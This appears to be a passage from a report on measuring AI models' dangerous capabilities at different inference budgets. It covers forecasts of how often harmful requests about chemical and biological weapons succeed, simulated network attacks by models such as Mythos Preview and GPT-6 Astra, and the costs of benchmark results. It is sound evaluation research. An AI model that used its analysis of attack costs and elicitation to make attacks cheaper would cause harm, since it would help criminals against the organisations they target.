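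The gap is so large because saved progress removes the need to pass every milestone in a row. An attacker with a 1 in 20 chance at each of four milestones needs 160,000 complete runs on average if every failure means starting over. If progress is saved, each milestone takes about 20 attempts, so the whole task takes about 80. Many real attacks allow at least some progress to be saved. For example, a hacker who has stolen a password can usually try the next step several times before anyone changes it. A tester who reports only the success rate of complete runs could therefore make an attack that needs few attempts look infeasible.

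Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the figures of 185 and ten depend on assumptions that the test doesn't check. The prepared states must be at least as favourable as those the model would reach on its own, there must be no shortcuts, and the model must not improve from one attempt to the next.

### Measuring an expert's help in bits

When a model couldn't pass a milestone, Phuong and colleagues measured how much help it needed. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model produced N possible outputs at each step, and the researchers sorted them by the probability the model assigned them, highest first. An expert then chose the first output that seemed likely to make progress. The further down the list that output was, the more help the researchers counted.

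Phuong and colleagues expressed this help in bits. Choosing the output in position i cost log<sub>2</sub>(i(i + 1)) bits, which is 1 bit for the top output, 2.6 for the next and 3.6 for the one after that. They added up the bits for all the steps and estimated the model's chance of succeeding without help as

2<sup>−bits</sup>.

If the expert chose the top output, then the third, then the top one again, the total would be 5.6 bits and the estimated chance would be 1 in 48.

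As with a cipher, each extra bit doubles the expected number of attempts. If a run costs $1, a task that needs 10 bits of help, and so has an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024, would take an expected 1,024 runs and cost an attacker $1,024. About 710 runs would give an even chance of success. At 40 bits, the expected cost is $1.1 trillion, and an even chance would cost about $760 billion. A person with modest savings could afford the 10-bit task, but no government could justify paying for the 40-bit one. Cheaper computation would not change that soon, because the price of a run would have to fall about a billionfold before the 40-bit task cost as little as the 10-bit task does now.

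Højmark and colleagues found little relationship between success rates estimated from bits of help and measured success rates. They used three expert-guided runs per task, with 16 outputs to choose from at each step, and the estimates were too low on every task. A cut-off based on bits of help would be convenient for testers, but these results suggest it would be inaccurate.

The simplest task shows why. The model had to submit the number 1, double it, submit the result, and so on for eight steps. It succeeded in 96% of unaided runs, but the estimate was 0.4%. Each choice of the top output counts as one bit, which halves the estimated chance of success, even if all 16 outputs would have worked. Eight such choices reduce the estimate to 1 in 256, or 0.4%.

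Estimates based on bits of help are least reliable for long tasks. Højmark and colleagues point out that a tester could add trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to an easy task until it needed as many bits of help as a very hard one. A 40-bit task might be one that no one could afford to complete by repeated attempts, or it might be 40 easy steps that the model would get right almost every time. If an evaluator dismissed the task because repeated attempts would cost a trillion dollars, that estimate could be too high by a factor of nearly a trillion.

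The method can also overestimate the model's chance of success. If only one of 16 outputs is useful and it happens to be at the top of the list, the method gives the model a 50% chance at that step, although a random choice would succeed about 6% of the time. Bits of help may still show where a model gets stuck, but they can't set an upper limit on its chance of success.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

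Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how a model would behave across far more requests than they had tested. A developer might send a model 1,000 harmful requests before release and see it refuse them all. After release, the public might send millions, and some will be much more effective at getting it to comply than any in the test.

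Jones and colleagues studied requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each request, they measured the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model produces the harmful output. They usually calculated this for one specific harmful sentence, directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token. This let them measure chances far too small to observe by waiting for a success. A request that the model refuses every time in practice may still have an elicitation probability of one in a billion, and another may have one in a thousand.

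They then used extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The theory applies here because the danger comes mostly from the few most effective requests. If p is the highest elicitation probability in a set of n requests, they assumed that −log p shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold.

In an invented example, the most effective of 100 requests works once in 10<sup>8</sup> attempts, and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 10<sup>4</sup>, so a tenfold increase in requests has halved the exponent. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, the best of 10,000 requests will work once in 10<sup>2</sup> attempts and the best of 100,000 will work once in ten. A developer who tried 1,000 requests once each would almost certainly have seen no harmful output, but could have foreseen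 the risk by measuring the probabilities.

Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in each small test. They compared its forecasts with results from up to 90,000 requests. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Some of the misses were much larger. Across all the test sizes tried for the single most effective request, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous errors, because they falsely reassure the developer. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests.

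The forecasts were better in a smaller and more realistic experiment. Jones and colleagues sampled actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of the harmful instructions, rather than calculating the probability of one exact sentence. The forecasts for the most effective request were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. But Jones and colleagues tested only 10,000 requests and left out substances for which the model already gave the harmful answer easily.

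A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is good enough for some decisions. If the forecast cost of a successful attack is $10 million, the true cost could be anywhere from $1 million to $100 million, and even the low end is probably more than a criminal group could afford. If the forecast is $10,000, the range is $1,000 to $100,000, and where the true cost falls in it could decide whether the model needs more safeguards. Testers should report the range with the forecast and act on its lower end when the harm would be severe.

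These experiments also differ from a real attack in important ways. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test, while a popular model receives billions. The test requests came from the same source as the requests the researchers were trying to predict, and nobody adjusted them after refusals, although a determined attacker would. Jones and colleagues also studied whether a model gives away information in a single answer. To forecast success at a long hacking task, testers would need a similar way to measure very small probabilities. Measuring the probability of one exact sequence of commands would not be enough, because it would miss the other sequences that work.

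### One actor's budget and many users' attempts

So far, k has been the number of runs that one attacker can afford. A developer that releases a model to the public also has to consider all the attackers together. Jones and colleagues call the chance that at least one request produces the harmful output the aggregate risk. If the requests have elicitation probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on up to p<sub>n</sub>, it equals

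1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − p<sub>n</sub>).

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds can be high even when each attempt is very unlikely to work. For example, if 1,000 malicious users each make ten attempts at a task with a success rate of 1 in 10,000, each user has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 63%.

None of these users could count on success, so the task would not be practically solvable for any of them if the required probability were, for example, 50%. But if one success could cause a disaster, the developer should care about the 63% chance that at least one of them succeeds. The required probability in the definition therefore has to depend on how many people might try. To keep the chance of any success below 1% among 1,000 equally capable attackers, the developer would have to keep each attacker's chance below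 about 1 in 100,000.

Adding up everyone's attempts can also exaggerate the danger. Most users have no interest in causing harm, so the total should include only the attempts of those who do. Users working separately can't build on each other's progress. In the task with four milestones and a 1 in 20 chance at each, an attacker who keeps the milestones already passed has a 99% chance of finishing in 200 attempts. If 1,000 such attackers work separately and make ten attempts each, they make 50 times as many attempts in total, but the chance that at least one of them finishes is only 64%.

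A tester worried about a well-funded group should therefore give the model one large budget and let it save its progress. For a public release, the tester also needs to estimate how many malicious users there will be and how often each will try. The two risks can combine if users share what they find. Once someone posts instructions that reliably work, the next user needs only one run, however many failed attempts it took others to find them.

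## The UK AI Security Institute's tests at larger budgets

An attacker with a large budget can make repeated attempts or let a single run continue for longer. AISI has measured how much longer runs help, mostly in hacking but also in software, mathematics and medicine.

### How the tests worked

McFadyen and colleagues carried out the broadest of these studies, with up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. They tested six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, on five of the benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (real software problems), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench (medical conversations). They added AISI's existing results on two hacking benchmarks. Ten models had attempted a set of 71 capture-the-flag exercises, and five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated attack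 on a company network.

Each model attempted each task five times, with a limit of 5 million to 100 million tokens depending on the benchmark. It summarised its earlier work whenever the accumulated text passed 130,000 tokens.

On the five main benchmarks, a model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and in half of the runs it was told whether each answer was correct. A second model compared recent submissions and ended the run if three or more in a row meant the same thing, so that the testers wouldn't pay to keep running a model that was stuck. On the hacking tasks, the model was always told whether it had completed the task.

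McFadyen and colleagues used the same simple tools throughout. They regard their figures as a lower bound because tailoring the tools to a particular task might give better results at the same budget.

### Reading a success-by-budget curve

A success-by-budget curve plots the share of tasks solved against the inference compute allowed. To draw one, McFadyen and colleagues noted how many tokens each run had used when the model first gave a correct answer. The height of the curve at a budget of t tokens is

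S(t) = (runs with a correct answer within t tokens) / (all runs).

The curve never falls, because a run keeps its credit even if the model later replaces the correct answer with a wrong one. On HealthBench, which awards partial marks, the researchers used each run's best score. For The Last Ones, they used the share of the attack's 32 steps that the model had completed.

They then measured how steeply each curve was still rising when it reached the cap, the largest budget they allowed:

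slope at the cap = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log<sub>10</sub> 2.

The top line is the gain from the last doubling of the budget. Dividing it by log<sub>10</sub> 2, or about 0.3, converts it to the gain expected from a tenfold increase. For example, if a model's score rises from 40% to 43% as the budget goes from 5 million to 10 million tokens, the slope is about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues call a slope below one point "weak remaining growth" and treat the curve as having plateaued. A slope that low means the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

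This rule is stricter for some benchmarks than for others. The capture-the-flag tasks give 355 runs per model, so one run that first succeeds in the second half of the budget adds 0.28 points, and the curve still counts as flat. FrontierMath has only 12 tasks, which gives 60 runs per model under each feedback condition, so one such success adds 1.7 points and produces a slope of 5.5. A FrontierMath curve may therefore count as "still rising" because of a single run.

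A curve can also be flat because it has not started to rise yet. According to AISI, no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million and counted only completed attacks would have seen a flat line at zero, and might have concluded that more computation was useless. Counting the 32 steps separately avoids this mistake by showing that the models were making progress.

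### Where larger budgets helped

The table compares scores at each benchmark's usual budget with scores at the cap, averaged over the six models. Where published tests use a range of budgets, the usual budget is the top of the range. The increase from the usual budget to the cap differs widely between benchmarks, so the last column spreads each gain evenly over that increase.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
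|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are large but imprecise, with margins of 10 to 11 points either way. Some of the FrontierMath problems may also have been in the newer models' training data.

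TerminalBench scores rose by 1.3 points, which is a lot for a budget increase of only 37%, and all six models were still improving at the cap. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench stayed nearly flat. On HealthBench, every model plateaued within the usual 16,000 tokens, even though the cap was more than 600 times higher. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked medical knowledge that no amount of reasoning could supply, though the grading or the tools may also have limited their scores.

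All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag hacking tasks at 50 million tokens, so even their scores at that budget are lower bounds on their ability.

On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest and the newest had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stalled early in the attack, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. Testers who report a plateau should therefore also report how far the model got. If it didn't get far, more tokens alone probably won't make it dangerous, although better tools might, but if it completed most of the task, it may be dangerous already.

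### Two figures for the same software tasks

In its blog post about this research, AISI says that larger budgets raised performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues report gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same benchmarks.

The figures differ because they start from different budgets. AISI's post compares 1 million tokens with 10 million. The paper starts at 7.3 million for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, and the SWE-Bench Pro figure is above the post's larger budget. Most of the improvement on these tasks came at budgets below the paper's starting points.

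Neither starting budget is obviously right. Published tests on TerminalBench limit the time per task rather than the tokens. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that their models would use 7.3 million tokens in 3.3 hours, the longest limit for any task, but half of the tasks have limits of 15 minutes or less. Their range for a usual budget starts at about 930,000 tokens, close to the starting budget in AISI's post. A claim that larger budgets "add little" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the starting budget.

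Many published results omit the token or cost limit. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported scores on these benchmarks, including papers, leaderboards and developers' announcements. Of these, 42 did not state a token limit and 57 did not state a cost limit.

### What newer models gain from the extra tokens

Newer models generally did better at large budgets, and McFadyen and colleagues divided the improvement into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs. Efficiency is how few tokens the model writes to solve those tasks, and reliability is how often it solves them. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, greater reach means new attacks become possible, while greater efficiency and reliability make existing attacks cheaper.

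On the capture-the-flag tasks, the chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by about 49 percentage points between the oldest model and the newest. Reliability rose by about 22 points, and the number of tokens written per solved task fell to about a quarter. Part of that drop might reflect which tasks each model could solve, but the number still fell by a factor of 2.5 on the 27 tasks within reach of every model.

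Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones, while reliability improved on five and efficiency on four. But in work it has yet to publish in full, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

Requiring two successes makes sense for comparing models, since it excludes lucky runs, but it is the wrong rule for deciding whether an attack is affordable. If a model breaks into a server once in five runs, an attacker who pays $10 a run can expect to spend about $50 per success.

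### One long run or several short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also tested whether it was better to spend a token budget on one long run (serial spending) or several shorter ones (parallel spending). They kept the total number of tokens the same and counted a task as solved if any run solved it, as in pass@k. The table shows the results at each benchmark's cap and the smallest total budget at which ten runs did better than one.

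| Benchmark | One run | Ten shorter runs | Ten runs do better from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million tokens |

Splitting the budget helps only if each run is still long enough to finish the task. A model can answer an exam question in a few thousand tokens, so ten fresh attempts work better than one long attempt. Software and mathematics problems take much longer, and a tenth of the budget often isn't enough. Newer models also gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, the three newest solved fewer problems with ten short runs than with one long run.

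Ten attempts also give a faulty grader ten chances to accept a wrong answer. To check for this, the researchers had two stronger models regrade a sample. On Humanity's Last Exam, the original grader had accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, far too few to explain a gain of 19 points. On HealthBench, where scores mostly fall between 0 and 1, it had scored about 17% of answers too high by more than 0.2 and about as many too low.

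Part of HealthBench's 28-point gain may be grading error. Only the best of ten answers matters here, so an answer marked too high can turn a failure into a success, while one marked too low makes no difference if another answer succeeds. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out, as they would in an average.

The researchers did not repeat this comparison on the hacking tasks. No model completed one of those tasks, The Last Ones, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who divided 100 million tokens into ten equal runs would probably have seen no completed attacks. A tester who wants to know what an attacker could do with a given budget should try both one long run and several shorter ones.

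### What a longer hacking run costs

A success at 50 million tokens is cheap enough that it is probably within reach of most attackers. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular instead limited its runs to 1,000 turns, and its average costs ranged from under $1 for easy tasks to $20 for most hard ones, approaching $100 for a few.

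Someone with little money could afford most of these runs. The late successes needed an unusually large budget but still cost less than a pair of shoes, so a tester who ignored them because of that budget would miss affordable attacks.

Testers pay more than attackers because they have to run many tasks many times. At $10 a run, five runs at each of 71 tasks cost $3,550 per model. Ruling out success rates above 1% with 95% confidence, which takes about 300 runs per task with no successes, would cost about $213,000. In AISI's results, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain costs more to measure. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that ends testing where the estimates are already precise and continues where they are uncertain.

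Irregular proposed measuring an attack's affordability by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. That figure depends on when the attacker gives up on a run. Suppose a run stopped at 5 million tokens costs $1 and succeeds 1% of the time, so each success costs $100. A run stopped at 25 million tokens costs $5 and succeeds 25% of the time, so each success costs $20. A run stopped at 50 million tokens costs $10 but succeeds only 28% of the time, so the cost per success rises to about $36.

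These numbers are invented, but AISI and Irregular both found that cost fell and then rose as the budget increased on their difficult tasks. Very short runs rarely succeed, and very long ones waste money on attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point of the curve is the best estimate of what a competent attacker would pay. A tester who measured the cost at only one budget could overestimate it several times over.

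### Simulated attacks on whole networks

Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, whereas The Last Ones requires a model to carry out a whole attack on a small company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Folkerts and colleagues described The Last Ones in a 2026 paper, *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios*.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, as AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. The later version of Mythos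 Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower.

McFadyen and colleagues report that the tests by Folkerts and colleagues cost about $80 per run. If each Mythos Preview run cost the same, a completed attack would have cost about $270 with the first version and $130 with the second. Those tests came before Mythos Preview, so the true figures may be higher.

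In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results from a harder network, a simulated company with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

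The real cost of attacking a similar company could be higher. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than intended. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. However, better tools or human guidance could improve the models' results, and AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

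Even allowing for large errors, these sums are far below what a criminal group could spend, let alone a state. With $1 million, an attacker could pay for more than 2,000 runs at GPT-6 Astra's price. None of AISI's tests cost nearly enough for a tester to dismiss a success on the grounds that no one could afford it.

Longer attacks may need much larger budgets. AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a week-long task billions. The relationship is loose, but it means a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

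At the prices implied by the tests on The Last Ones and by GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, a billion tokens would cost between $800 and $2,300. Many attackers could pay that. A test capped at 100 million tokens can't rule out attacks that would take an expert several weeks.

### The low cap that AISI keeps

AISI still limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks progress over time. It does this to estimate each model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in an expert's working time, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes on hacking tasks.

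AISI says it keeps the cap low so that results are comparable across models and the tests stay difficult enough to measure anything. Without the cap, the best models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do.

Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the cap lowers their measured performance most and makes progress look slower than it is. AISI later found that, for models from the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives the corresponding doubling times as 40 to 50 days at the higher budget and 67 to 91 days at the lower one.

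The estimated time horizon of the best models also rose, from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because AISI's longest task in May 2026 took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more.

A low cap is therefore reasonable for showing that models are improving, but unsuitable for deciding whether one has crossed a capability threshold. For that decision, success within 2.5 million tokens is much stronger evidence than failure. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time within that limit, which is strong evidence of danger because it shows that the attacks need little computation. GPT-5.5 reliably solved only five of the six, but it solved the remaining one on every attempt once AISI removed the cap, so its failures under the cap were not evidence of safety.

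McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models across the same wide range of budgets instead of at a single budget. Otherwise a developer could test last year's model with 50 million tokens and this year's with 5 million, and wrongly conclude that progress had stalled. Matching tokens is enough for tracking progress, but a million tokens from one model can cost many times more than a million from another. To find out which model is more useful to an attacker with $500, testers should give each model the same amount of money instead.

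AISI is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test by checking whether a model's performance has stopped improving as the budget grows. For the capture-the-flag tasks, that budget may be above 50 million tokens. Until testers find it, they should report the score as a lower bound and state the budget they used.

### Whether feedback gives models unrealistic help

Someone could object that these tests are too generous because they tell the model whether each answer is correct. The model can use this feedback to stop or try something else, but a real attacker may not have it.

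McFadyen and colleagues' results support this objection for some tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. Raising the budget from the usual level to the cap added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. But on FrontierMath, the larger budget added about 12 points with feedback and 11 without it. On TerminalBench, feedback did not clearly affect whether the model eventually succeeded. Models can often check their own work on tasks like these by running a program, so they depend less on an outside grader.

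The scoring of the runs without feedback was still somewhat generous. The researchers gave the model credit if any of its answers was correct, even though it didn't know which one was and, in practice, someone would have to choose. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept their correct answers. In a small trial, having a model pick the best answer from a list recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

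AISI ran the hacking tasks only with feedback, so it did not directly measure how much the feedback helped. The feedback probably gave little unfair advantage, because it told the models only whether they had finished. A real attacker can usually find that out too, for example by seeing whether a stolen password opens the account.

A more serious problem is that the tests did not limit how many times a model could fail. The networks in The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders, and AISI notes that models were not penalized for actions that would have set off security alerts. Zero Energy added automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. Against a real company, a few failed attempts might get the attacker locked out, making the rest of a 100-million-token budget useless. To estimate the risk to a well-defended target, testers should limit detectable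 mistakes as well as tokens.

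## o3 on ARC-AGI: how fast an unaffordable result becomes cheap

The successes in AISI's tests were cheap from the start. ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark unrelated to hazards, shows how quickly a result that almost nobody can afford can become cheap. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The organisers publish the cost of a result next to its score, so anyone can track how the cost of reaching the same score changes.

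### Why the organisers limit spending

ARC-AGI is meant to measure how well a system adapts to problems unlike those it has seen, but a system can also solve many of the puzzles by trying huge numbers of possible answers, which is a different ability. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that simple brute-force search could solve up to half of them years earlier, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 5%. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much searching went into it.

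ARC Prize limits the computing cost of each public leaderboard entry to $10,000. It also requires every reported result to include a measure of efficiency, such as cost, because the same model can now run on very different inference budgets.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a spending limit makes sense only as an estimate of what an attacker could pay. ARC Prize limits spending for a different reason, because it cares whether a system understood the puzzle or found the answer by trial and error. A hacker who steals a hospital's patient records does the same harm even if the model got in by trial and error.

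### The o3 result and its changing price

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had not yet released, on 100 private puzzles. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran o3 at two settings, one with 172 times as much computation as the other.

| | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
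| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per puzzle (latest estimate) | $26 | $4,560 |

The lower setting qualified for the leaderboard. The higher setting cost $456,000 for the full set, far over the limit. The extra computation roughly halved the share of unsolved puzzles, from 24.3% to 12.5%. The higher setting took only about ten times as long, presumably because many samples ran at the same time, so a time limit alone would have been a poor way to restrict computation.

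ARC Prize regarded the result as more than brute force, because no amount of spending on GPT-4 could have matched it. Even at the higher setting, o3 left about 9% of a separate public set of 400 puzzles unsolved, although people find those puzzles straightforward.

The cost estimates changed several times because OpenAI had not set a price for o3. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) noted that the lower setting cost $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each, and that the cost of the higher setting was undisclosed. ARC Prize first estimated the higher setting at about $3,000 a puzzle. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, it raised the estimate to about $30,000 in March 2025 because it now thought o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model at the time, was a better guide to the price. In December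 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which gives the $4,560 in the table.

o3's token count was the same throughout, but if the higher setting cost $30,000 a puzzle, the lower one would have cost about $170 a puzzle, or $17,000 for the full set, exceeding the $10,000 limit. Testers should record the number of tokens used for a success as well as the cost, so that others can recalculate the cost when the price changes.

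### From $4,560 to 52 cents

Less than two years later, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the same benchmark for $0.52 a puzzle. ARC Prize verified the result, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The cost per puzzle had fallen by a factor of about 8,800 from o3's higher setting, which Gemini also outscored, and by a factor of 50 from o3's lower setting. Because this took less than two years, the cost fell by factors of at least about 94 and 7 a year.

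The larger figure depends heavily on the estimated price of o3. The fall would be about 5,800-fold with ARC Prize's first estimate and about 58,000-fold with its highest. On any of these estimates, a result that only a wealthy organisation could once afford would now be affordable to almost anyone. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 to solve a puzzle, so compared with a person, o3's lower setting cost about five times as much and Gemini about a tenth as much.

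Other tasks may not get cheaper so quickly. ARC-AGI was a famous target, and OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. The first success may also have been unusually wasteful. At the time, a large collection of low-compute programs from ARC Prize's competition could together score 81% on another private set of puzzles. A tester who took o3's cost as the price of solving such puzzles would have missed a much cheaper existing method.

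### A $300 limit on unsolved mathematics

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark with a fixed budget for much harder problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, worked with the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who chose 68 unsolved conjectures posed or popularised by Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, so a computer can reliably check the proof even though nobody knew the answer beforehand.

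*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures, allowing each model one attempt per conjecture with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, at a cost of $218 and $247, in about 15 or 16 hours each. The other four models resolved none.

Astra was also unreleased, and OpenAI had not published its price, so the researchers calculated its costs at the rate for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to be about twice as expensive, so attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Astra also resolved a third conjecture, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it from the score because it cost $405, which was over the limit.

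They then made further attempts with larger budgets and different arrangements of the model's tools. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five conjectures.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

If Astra's price fell by slightly more than half, the cheapest success on each of these conjectures would cost no more than $300. The score under a fixed spending limit can therefore change within months, even if the model doesn't improve.

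All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. The 14 successful attempts cost only about $4,600, or 2% of the $220,000.

The benchmark run cost about $10,000 per resolved conjecture, and the full set of attempts cost about $44,000. But someone who already knew that Astra could resolve conjecture 74 could do it again for less than $300. Similarly, an attacker would pay for every failure when searching many targets for one that the model can break into, but might pay for only one run if they already knew of a vulnerable target. Testers estimating what an attack would cost should report both the cost of the full search and the cost of repeating a known success.

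Astra's failures are weak evidence that it could not solve the other conjectures. It completed two to five attempts at each of 56 of them, 172 in total, and all failed. At the 95% confidence level, three failures at a single conjecture are consistent with a success rate as high as 63%. Astra solved conjectures 548 and 571 only once each in three attempts, so a single attempt at either could easily have failed.

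The result also went out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the solutions, counted 17 solved conjectures by 29 October 2026, less than two months after the announcement. Many came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The count doesn't prove that the price had fallen, because OpenAI may have used a better model or spent far more than $300 per problem.

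### Competing estimates of the fall in price

A few striking examples can't establish how fast prices usually fall. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated the rate from the cost of running models on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the price per token, then fitted an equation that can be written as

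ln(cost) = a + b × logit(score) + c × t,

where t is time in years and logit(score) is ln(score/(1 − score)), which spreads out scores close to 0% or 100%. The constant c measures how cost changes when the score stays the same. If c is −2.3, for example, the cost falls tenfold each year.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. That estimate covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The fall was almost half as large when they included every model. Attackers can choose the cheapest model that works, so the faster rate is more relevant to them.

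The rate at which prices fell also varied with difficulty. On a set of advanced science questions, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold. The estimate for software problems, the test closest to hacking, is imprecise because it rests on only 21 price observations.

While old achievements became cheaper to reproduce, the cost of running the most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes this combination as a challenge for anyone preparing for new AI capabilities. Testers will probably keep finding new successes that look too expensive to worry about but may quickly fall in price.

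Other estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. It cautioned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last. Prices per token can also overstate the savings, since newer models often use more tokens on the same task. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated an overall fall of 13-fold a year, based on the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across different models and token budgets.

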